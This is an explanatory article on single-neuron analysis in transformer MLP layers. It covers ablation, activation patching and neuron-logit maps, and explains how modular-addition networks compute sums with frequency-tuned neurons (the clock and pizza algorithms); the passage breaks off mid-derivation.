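# Single-neuron analysis of the algorithms learned by transformer MLPs

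## What a neuron in a transformer is, and how researchers come to study one

Single-neuron analysis examines the smallest working parts of a trained neural network, its neurons, one at a time to find out what the network computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. A network learns its algorithms during training, which adjusts its weights, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are right. No one writes the algorithms down, so researchers have to recover them from the weights.

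Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be plain numbers in a toy problem, and gives each one a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. Both layers add their results to the vector they started from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

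$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after block $i$, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are what the attention layer and the MLP layer of that block added. After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible output, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

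An MLP layer is wide. It typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a list of input weights $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a list of output weights $v_i$. For a residual stream vector $x$, the layer computes

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad h_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

This leaves out a constant that some models add at the end. The weighted sum $z_i$ is the neuron's pre-activation, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns it into the activation $h_i$. In the simplest case $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron with a pre-activation of −1.3 adds nothing, and one with a pre-activation of 2 adds $2v_i$. The input changes only the amount a neuron contributes, never the direction. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses common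 names for the two lists of weights. The "key" measures how well the input matches a learned pattern, and the "value" is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when the input matches.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP. In the formula given in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, each neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is $\sigma$ of one weighted sum multiplied by the other weighted sum. The activation can therefore be negative even where $\sigma$ gives only positive numbers. The MLP's output is still the sum of each neuron's activation times its output weights.

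Researchers can split a layer's output neuron by neuron because it is a sum of one vector per neuron. A layer with 512 neurons adds 512 vectors to the residual stream. This split is exact only for the layer's own output. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the total, so the combined effect of two neurons can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### What one can examine in a neuron

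A neuron fires when its activation rises well above its resting level, and researchers can find out what makes it fire from data or from the model's weights. In a toy problem with two input numbers, they can run every pair and plot the activations as a grid. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so they collect the passages of text that activate the neuron most strongly, and the results depend on the text sampled. For weights, Elhage and colleagues explain that in a one-layer transformer, multiplying the tokens' starting vectors by a neuron's input weights shows how strongly each token excites or inhibits the neuron, either directly or through a given attention head.

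The output weights tell what the neuron writes. On their own they are a direction in the residual stream and hard to read, but multiplying them by the unembedding matrix gives a number for each possible output. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for a whole layer at once:

$$W_L = W_U W_{out}$$

Here $W_{out}$ holds the output weights of all the neurons and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Their product $W_L$ is the neuron-logit map, whose column $i$ lists how much one unit of neuron $i$'s activation adds to each logit. For the last MLP layer, this is the neuron's full effect on the logits, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply before the unembedding. For earlier layers, it is only the direct effect, because later layers also use the neuron's output.

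Neither view shows whether the network depends on the neuron, so researchers test this by intervening. In ablation, they replace a component's activation and run the network again to see what it does worse. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. For example, if a neuron's activation is near 5 on every input, setting it to 0 removes both the information in its small variations and a nearly constant value that later layers may rely on.

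Activation patching is more selective. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If copying one component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching a component that only registers that the sentence is in English would not have this effect, because both prompts are in English.

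The direction of the copying affects which neurons a researcher identifies as important. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer. Spoiling one of them in a run that works changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Repairing either one in a run that fails restores the answer, so this test identifies both. If the network needs the two neurons together, spoiling either one breaks the answer, but repairing only one doesn't restore it.

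Studying neurons one at a time can miss neurons that matter as a group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Zeroing any one of the six does almost nothing, so someone who ablated neurons one by one would probably dismiss them all. Zeroing all six together shifts the probability of the model's preferred next word, which averaged 0.57 beforehand, by 0.42 on average. Zeroing six randomly chosen neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged.

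### From the layer to the neuron

Researchers tend to study single neurons late in an analysis. They first find the layer that matters, usually by patching or ablating whole layers in turn. Then they work out what that layer computes as a whole, for instance which quantities can be read from its activations, before they examine individual neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend moving from coarse to fine in this way as a rule of thumb for patching. Nanda and colleagues did this in their study of a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, where they established which waves the layer as a whole represents before fitting a formula to each neuron. The end product is a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is enough to carry out the task.

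One reason for the delay is the number of neurons. Each layer has 14,336, so the six layers that hold the "an" neurons contain 86,016, and the model's 32 layers contain about 459,000. Ablating each neuron in the model once, on a single prompt, takes about 459,000 runs. The "an" example suggests that researchers may have to test pairs, and a single layer has about 103 million of them.

The other reason, probably the more serious one, is the lack of a hypothesis. A neuron's activations over all inputs form a table of numbers, and a patient observer can find some description that fits it after the fact. An account of the whole layer provides a hypothesis to test. For example, if the layer represents waves of certain frequencies, researchers can check whether each neuron follows one of them. Elhage and colleagues had no such account for the language models they studied in 2021. They found it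 hard to form hypotheses about most MLP neurons and devoted their paper to attention instead.

This order is customary, but some good work departs from it. The phrase "zooming in" goes back to *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They could start with neurons because images quickly suggest hypotheses. If the pictures that activate a neuron all show curves at one angle, they could test whether it detects those curves. Shilov and colleagues also start from neurons, but they automate the search. Their method records which neurons influence the prediction on each of ten million prompts and groups those that repeatedly appear together. They then ask what each group does.

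### Why the neuron is a natural unit

A layer's output is a vector, which can be split along any set of axes. The reason to split it along neurons is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector is (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so turning back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, so the neurons' own axes are special to the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. They argue that the residual stream has none, because one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a network with the same behavior.

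A privileged basis encourages training to give single neurons a meaning but doesn't guarantee it, and the contrast with the residual stream is less sharp than the argument implies. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the hidden states of 12 language models axis by axis. Matched axes in different models had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in every pair of models, and one might have expected no gap in hidden states.

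The main obstacle to interpreting neurons one at a time is that some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a shared visual feature that might explain this and found none. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in language models.

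### Modular addition and waves on a circle

Much of what researchers know about single neurons comes from networks trained on modular addition. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) explain this operation with a clock, where five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 13 wraps round to 1. More generally, $a + b \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$. The task suits this research because it is small and completely known. With $p = 113$ there are 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can run the network on every pair and compare each output with the right answer.

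The clock face also suggests a way to represent the numbers. Place 0 to $p-1$ at equal distances round a circle, so that the number $n$ sits at the angle $2\pi n/p$. The cosine and sine of the angle are then the point's two coordinates. One can also go round faster, using the angle $2\pi k n/p$ for a whole number $k$. This $k$ is the frequency: the number of full cycles the wave completes as $n$ runs once through all the numbers. For $p = 7$ the cosine waves take these values:

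| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| $k=2$ | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=3$ | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

Frequency 4 would repeat the row for frequency 3, so seven numbers allow only three different frequencies. For $p = 113$ there are 56.

A network that can compute one of these waves at $a + b$ doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, and a wave of any whole-number frequency has the same value at 9 as at 2, which is the correct answer modulo 7.

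A wave can also be shifted. In $\cos(2\pi k n/p - \varphi)$, the phase $\varphi$ sets where on the number circle the wave peaks. With $p = 7$, $k = 1$ and $\varphi = 2 \cdot 2\pi/7$, the peak moves from 0 to 2. Adding a cosine and a sine of the same frequency in the right proportions gives a wave of any phase, so two coefficients are enough to describe any wave of a given frequency.

The discrete Fourier transform uses this to rewrite any list of $p$ numbers, for odd $p$, as a constant plus a cosine and a sine wave of each frequency. For $p = 7$, the seven numbers become one constant and six coefficients, and no information is lost. To find the cosine coefficient for frequency $k$, one multiplies the list entry by entry with the cosine wave of that frequency, adds up the products and multiplies the total by $2/p$. The sine coefficients are found the same way, using the sine wave.

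A neuron's activations on the inputs 0 to 6 might be 5.00, 2.55, 1.20, 4.25, 4.25, 1.20 and 2.55. Their Fourier transform has a constant of 3, a coefficient of 2 for the cosine of frequency 2, and zeros everywhere else, which reveals a single wave that is hard to see in the list. A neuron that fires only for the input 0, as an entry in a lookup table would, has equal cosine coefficients at all three frequencies. A transform with only a few large coefficients is therefore a sign of periodic structure. When activations depend on two inputs, $a$ and $b$, researchers apply the transform along both, and the building blocks become products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$.

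Pearce and colleagues used the transform to sort the 24 neurons of a network that adds modulo 67, assigning each neuron to the frequency where its coefficient was largest. In one trained network the frequencies were 4, 5, 7 and 26, and other training runs produced different sets. The few frequencies a network uses are called its key frequencies, and the neurons that share one form a frequency cluster.

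### How well a formula fits a neuron

Real neurons rarely follow a wave exactly, so researchers need a measure of fit. The usual one is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum (h - \hat{h})^2}{\sum (h - \bar{h})^2}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation on an input, $\hat{h}$ is the formula's prediction, $\bar{h}$ is the neuron's average, and both sums run over all inputs. A perfect formula scores 1. A formula that always predicts the average scores 0.

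Suppose a ReLU neuron has the $k = 1$ row of the table as its pre-activation. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the activations are 1, 0.62, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.62. The best fit using a constant plus a wave of frequency 1 explains 85% of their variance. Most of the remaining variance is at frequency 2, which ReLU introduced. A single-frequency fit can therefore explain well under 100% of the variance in a neuron's activations even when its pre-activation is a pure wave.

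A high score on this measure can also mislead. The measure treats all variation alike, and the few percent that a formula misses could be the part the rest of the network relies on. Researchers can check this with another form of ablation, replacing the neuron's real activation with the formula's value. Nanda and colleagues did this with the neurons they had fitted, then compared the network's error and accuracy with those of the original.

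## The modular addition network whose neurons are tuned to single frequencies

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-block transformer with four attention heads, an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Its input is three tokens, the numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign. It must output $a + b \bmod 113$ at the equals sign. They left out the rescaling step that most transformers apply before the unembedding, so a neuron's activation reaches the logits through matrix multiplication alone.

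They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. Their wider aim was to explain grokking, where a network memorizes its training examples early but starts to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. Here that happened after about 10,000 passes through the data. They used weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero throughout training. The finished network answers practically every pair correctly. Its loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the right answer, is about $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998.

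They also checked whether the residual stream from before the MLP layer carried part of the answer. Setting its direct contribution to the logits to zero left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to only $9.1 \cdot 10^{-7}$. The logits are therefore close to the neuron-logit map $W_L$ times the 512 activations, so explaining the neurons explains nearly all of the answer.

### The algorithm, read from the layer as a whole

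Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm they found Fourier multiplication. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so that $\cos(w_k n)$ is the cosine wave of frequency $k$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Look up $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few frequencies $k$.
2. Multiply these waves in pairs and combine the products into waves of the sum. With $s = w_k a$ and $t = w_k b$, so that $s + t = w_k(a+b)$, the identities are

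$$\cos(s+t) = \cos s\,\cos t - \sin s\,\sin t$$

$$\sin(s+t) = \sin s\,\cos t + \cos s\,\sin t$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. Add up the results over the frequencies. The total is the logit of $c$.

For example, 70 + 50 is 120. Each of these waves has the same value at 120 as at 7, so $\cos(w_k(120 - c))$ equals 1 at $c = 7$ for every frequency and is below 1 for every other answer.

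Most of these steps are easy for a network. Each number has its own starting vector, so step 1 is a table lookup. The values $\cos(w_k c)$ do not depend on the input and can be stored in the weights, which makes steps 3 and 4 a matrix multiplication. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Weighted sums cannot do that, so this step needs a nonlinear part of the network.

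The evidence for the algorithm began with the network's two ends. A Fourier transform of the starting vectors has noticeable coefficients at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and five of them matter later on: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the key frequencies. At the other end, the columns of $W_L$ contain waves of the same five frequencies and almost nothing else. In symbols,

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \cos(w_k)\, u_k^T + \sin(w_k)\, v_k^T$$

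where $k$ runs over the key frequencies, $\cos(w_k)$ and $\sin(w_k)$ stand for lists of 113 values, one for each answer $c$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are lists of 512 numbers, one for each neuron. The part of $W_L$ that this formula misses is under 0.55% of the whole in size. A matrix of this form has rank 10, which means that only ten weighted sums of the 512 activations can affect the logits.

Nanda and colleagues then computed each of the ten sums for all pairs of inputs and took its Fourier transform. For $u_{14}$, the two largest terms were the two products in the first identity of step 2, with coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. Because these are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, the sum is close to $44.1\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$. A single wave of $a+b$ explains 93.2% of the variance in this sum, and between 93.5% and 98.2% in each of the other nine. Keeping only the part of the activations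 that lies along the ten directions halved the loss to $1.19 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Removing that part and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

Some of this result follows from the network's accuracy. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on the study by an interpretability researcher, points out that a network that answers accurately must contain $a+b$ somewhere near its end, so finding it there does not explain how it came about. But accuracy alone would not lead anyone to expect ten directions that carry clean waves of five frequencies, because a network could represent the sum in many other ways, for instance with a separate signal for each of the 113 answers.

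### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle a single frequency could do the job, since $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ has its maximum only at the right answer. The trouble is that some wrong answers come very close. With frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 times 8 is 112, one short of a full 113, and the wave has almost returned to its peak. Frequency 35 has the value −0.990 at the same offset, so adding the two waves removes the rival. At an offset of 16 both waves are near their peaks again, and frequency 52 helps to lower the total. With equal weights for all five frequencies, the scores come out as follows:

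| Distance from the right answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The waves all peak together at the right answer (constructive interference) and partly cancel everywhere else. No wrong answer scores higher than the one at a distance of 16 from the right answer.

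Combining several frequencies lets the network reach a low loss with smaller weights. For a loss of $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$, the correct logit has to exceed the others by about 15. With five waves, its lead over the next-highest logit is 2.41 per unit of amplitude, so an amplitude of about 6 is enough. With frequency 14 alone, the lead is 0.0015 per unit, so the wave would need an amplitude of nearly 10,000. Weight decay heavily penalizes the large weights this would require.

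McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found networks that use a single frequency, but only rarely and at the edge of the range of training settings they tried. Across many training runs and several architectures, the number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Each doubling of the modulus therefore adds about the same number of frequencies, so even large moduli need few.

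### Zooming in on single neurons

The ten directions are weighted sums over the whole layer, so this analysis did not require looking at individual neurons. The directions would exist even if every neuron carried a mixture of all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues determined whether different neurons carry different frequencies by examining the neurons one at a time.

Plotting each neuron's activations over all pairs of inputs gives a 113-by-113 grid. For neuron 0, the grid shows a pattern that repeats in both directions with frequency 42. The next four neurons show similar patterns.

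A formula then replaces the picture. For one frequency $w$, it approximates the activation as

$$h(a,b) \approx c_0 + c_1\cos(wa) + c_2\sin(wa) + c_3\cos(wb) + c_4\sin(wb)$$
$$+\; c_5\cos(wa)\cos(wb) + c_6\cos(wa)\sin(wb) + c_7\sin(wa)\cos(wb) + c_8\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines, because no term multiplies more than two of them. The Fourier transform of the grid gives the polynomial's nine coefficients directly. The transform has 12,768 coefficients besides the constant, and a formula for one frequency uses eight of them. Because the waves in the transform are orthogonal, the fraction of variance the formula explains is the sum of the squares of those eight coefficients divided by the sum of the squares of all 12,768.

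The last step is to find each neuron's best frequency. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, published a notebook that does this, apparently on the same trained network. For each neuron, it sums the squared coefficients at each frequency, picks the frequency with the largest sum, and records that frequency's share of the total.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 (84.6%) have more than 85% of their variance explained by one frequency, and that frequency is always one of the five. The 85% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it seems to fall in a natural gap. Balcells found that the neurons in the five clusters scored between 93% and 100%, with a separate group below them. His scores are slightly inflated because his total leaves out products of waves with different frequencies.

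The neurons' outputs are just as specialized. For the 44 neurons whose best frequency is 14, the corresponding columns of $W_L$ have non-negligible coefficients only for the sine and cosine of frequency 14. The other four clusters follow the same pattern. The network therefore consists largely of five parallel calculations, each with its own neurons, whose results are combined only when the logits are summed.

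Each of these neurons has an effect on the logits that is a wave in $c$, so when it fires it raises about half of the 113 logits and lowers the other half, and it cannot single out one answer. For example, a neuron of frequency 14 changes the logits of 20 and 28 by almost the same amount, because its wave repeats about every 8 answers.

### What happens when formulas replace the neurons

To check the fits, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values of their polynomials and left the other 79 neurons unchanged. The loss rose by 3%, from $2.41 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $2.48 \cdot 10^{-7}$, and the accuracy did not change. Balcells ran nearly the same test, and the loss fell by 7%. Both results suggest that the parts of the activations the polynomials miss make almost no difference to the network's performance.

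Nanda and colleagues then applied a stricter restriction, keeping only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ components of each neuron's activation at the key frequencies. This discards every term that depends on $a$ alone or on $b$ alone, and much of the product terms. The loss fell by 77%, to $5.54 \cdot 10^{-8}$.

An idealized neuron gives a sense of how much this throws away. McCracken and colleagues describe a neuron's pre-activation as one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, both of the same frequency. In the simplest case it is $\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)$. Averaged over all inputs, ReLU turns this into

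$$h \approx 0.41 + 0.50\cos(wa) + 0.50\cos(wb) + 0.27\cos(w(a+b)) + 0.27\cos(w(a-b))$$

plus small terms with other frequencies. The variance divides up like this:

| Part of the activation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Waves of $a$ alone and of $b$ alone | 74% |
| Wave of $a+b$ | 11% |
| Wave of $a-b$ | 11% |
| Everything else | 4% |

The polynomial covers the first three rows and scores 96%, but the algorithm uses only the second row. Real neurons will differ from the polynomial, partly because the attention layer has already changed their inputs, but most of what they do is probably not part of the algorithm either. A researcher who looked at such a neuron's grid would see that it fires for certain values of $a$ and certain values of $b$, but would learn little about how the network does addition.

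The same example shows why the fraction of variance explained could not have answered the question. A formula that contained everything in the polynomial except the wave of $a+b$, which is the only part the network needs, would still explain just over 85% of this neuron's variance and pass the threshold.

The neurons send the unneeded waves towards the logits, but the ten sums contain little besides waves of $a+b$, so the other waves must cancel between neurons. This cancellation also limits what the stricter test shows, because Nanda and colleagues removed the extra waves from the whole layer at once. Removing them from a single neuron would upset the cancellation and might well make the network worse. The 77% improvement suggests that the cancellation is imperfect and that the leftover waves act as noise, although the loss is so small with or without them that the network gives the same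 answers.

### The clusters and the 79 neurons left over

The clusters differ a good deal in size. For each cluster, the table lists the number of neurons Balcells counted, the strength of the wave $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ in the sums that Nanda and colleagues measured, and, in the last column, the loss Balcells found after removing the cluster.

| Key frequency | Neurons | Strength of the wave | Loss without the cluster |
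|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 44.1 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | 93 | 42.2 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 145 | 44.8 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 87 | 66.6 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 64 | 63.0 | 0.0244 |

A cluster's neuron count is a poor guide to its importance. Frequency 41 has more than twice as many neurons as frequency 52, but removing it does less than a tenth as much damage.

Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits and concluded that all five are necessary. Balcells concluded that the network can lose any one of them without failing catastrophically. Both conclusions are correct, because losing a frequency raises the loss at least a thousandfold, but the loss starts so low that even the worst case, 0.024, corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the right answer. Four frequencies are enough for the network to be right on most pairs, and the fifth raises the probability of the right answer to almost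 100%.

No single frequency describes the remaining 79 neurons well, about 15% of the layer. They respond to the same key frequencies, but Balcells found that they fire on practically every input. A ReLU neuron that always fires passes on a weighted sum of what it receives, so it cannot multiply anything. These neurons still help the network slightly, since dropping all 79 raised the loss from $1.9 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $1.1 \cdot 10^{-6}$.

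The 79 neurons could contribute in at least two ways. Two of the attention heads multiply waves before the MLP layer, and the 79 neurons may carry those products on to the logits. Or they may cancel some of the unneeded waves that the other 433 neurons send. The stricter test does not distinguish between these explanations, because it kept the waves of $a+b$ in all 512 neurons and removed everything that needed cancelling. If the test were repeated without the 79 neurons and the loss stayed low, cancellation would be the better explanation.

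### Other training runs

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four use the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

In each of the four runs, removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss. The task does little to determine which frequencies a run uses, so a neuron tuned to frequency 42 in one run has no fixed counterpart in the next, which may not use that frequency at all.

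Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers, the amount of training data and the method of keeping the network from memorizing. Every network that learned to generalize under weight decay used some version of Fourier multiplication, but sums of waves fit some networks' logits less well than others. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and a sum of two waves explained 64% of the variance in its logits, compared with 95% in the main run. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used more frequencies. At a dropout rate of 20% they used eight or nine, and the waves explained 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout forces a network to keep spare capacity, and that these networks had not finished training.

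The figures for these extra runs describe the logits and the weighted sums over the layer, and the count of 433 neurons comes from the main run alone. McCracken and colleagues later examined transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli, and found that first-layer neurons consistently follow a single frequency.

### Where the products come from

The polynomial lists the products in a neuron's activation, such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, but doesn't explain how the neuron computes them. A neuron adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, and neither operation is a multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, call this the main gap in the 2023 study. That study describes the waves that enter and leave the MLP layer, but treats the step between them as a black box. To know what the layer does with a pair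 of inputs, one still has to run it on that pair. *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* goes further and questions whether the network uses the identities of step 2 at all.

Part of the answer lies in the attention layer. Nanda and colleagues found that the share of attention that each head gives to $a$ is itself close to a wave:

$$0.5 + \gamma\,[\cos(w(a+\theta)) - \cos(w(b+\theta))]$$

with constants $\gamma$ and $\theta$ that differ between heads. A head multiplies this share by the information it copies from $a$, which also consists of waves, and the result contains products. Two heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two both follow frequency 42, but their shares add up to almost exactly 1 and they copy nearly the same information, so their products cancel. Their effect is to make the waves of all five frequencies larger.

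The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore have to come mostly from ReLU, and those three clusters contain 276 of the 433 neurons. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly concludes that attention in such networks acts as a weak nonlinearity, which gives a few first-layer neurons an extra term in $a+b$ on top of the usual two waves.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which letters can stand for numbers. Given $c = 1$, $b = 17$, $a = 42$ and then $b + 19$, it has to output 36. The attention layers find the number each letter stands for and deliver both numbers to the network's only MLP layer, which has 512 neurons. The MLP layer's input is very nearly the sum of two vectors, one for each number, whether the problem used letters or digits. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this last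 part of the network and fed it such sums directly, it got 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs right, or all but about two.

Since attention only adds in this network, ReLU has to supply the products. Exoo and colleagues compared the neurons' pre-activations with a formula from earlier theoretical work by Andrey Gromov,

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}n + \alpha\right) + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}m + \beta\right)$$

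where $n$ and $m$ are the two numbers and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are phases. The grid for neuron 70 matches the predicted grid for $k = 11$ almost perfectly. This is one neuron from one training run, and they give no count of how many others match equally well. It does show that a neuron can follow the predicted wave in a network that has a second task to learn besides addition.

The formula contains no product and no wave of $n + m$. ReLU introduces both, mixed with waves that addition does not need, so the explanation has to involve many neurons at once. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases together give the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

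## How neurons of one frequency jointly compute a sum that none computes alone

The formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to 433 tuned neurons do not explain how ReLU produces a wave of $a+b$. Yip and colleagues tried to work this out, and they measure understanding by how much computation it takes to check an explanation. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 pairs of inputs, and the layer they studied has about 131,000 weights, so running the layer on every pair takes about 456 million multiplications. They wanted an explanation that someone could check from the weights alone, in roughly as many steps as there are weights.

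### The clock and the pizza

The type of network they used comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who described a second algorithm for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers with every head's attention to $a$ and $b$ fixed at one half each, so that attention can only add, as well as networks with learned attention like that of Nanda and colleagues. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, and the one they found under constant attention the pizza.

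Both algorithms begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. In the pizza algorithm, as Yip and colleagues summarize it, attention then averages the two points. Write $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a key frequency $k$. The midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, which is not yet an answer. Take $p = 7$ and $k = 1$. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies in the direction of position 2.5, while the midpoint of 6 and 6 is position 6, on the exact opposite side of the circle. Yet both pairs add up to 5 modulo 7. Doubling the angle removes the discrepancy, because twice 2.5 is 5 and twice 6 is 12, which is also 5. The MLP layer carries out this doubling, and the logit of each answer $c$ becomes a sum over the key frequencies of

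$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock's logits have only the second factor. The pizza's extra factor is a weakness because it shrinks towards zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint falls near the center. With $p = 59$ and frequency 12, the factor is only 0.03 for inputs that differ by 27. Other frequencies place the same inputs elsewhere on the circle, and the factor is 0.73 at frequency 18, 0.34 at frequency 21 and 0.98 at frequency 22. A network with all four frequencies can therefore still compute the correct answer.

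Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. How its ReLU neurons do this remained an open question.

### Twice the phase

Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers with constant attention, each with 512 neurons, and analyzed one of them in detail. That model answers all 3,481 pairs correctly, and its key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22. A single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations and more than 98% of the variance in most neurons' effects on the logits. A neuron's pre-activation and its effect on the logits almost always have the same frequency, so the neurons again cluster by frequency.

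Within a cluster, neurons differ mainly in phase. Apart from its overall size, a neuron's pre-activation is

$$\tfrac12\cos(wa+\varphi) + \tfrac12\cos(wb+\varphi) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)$$

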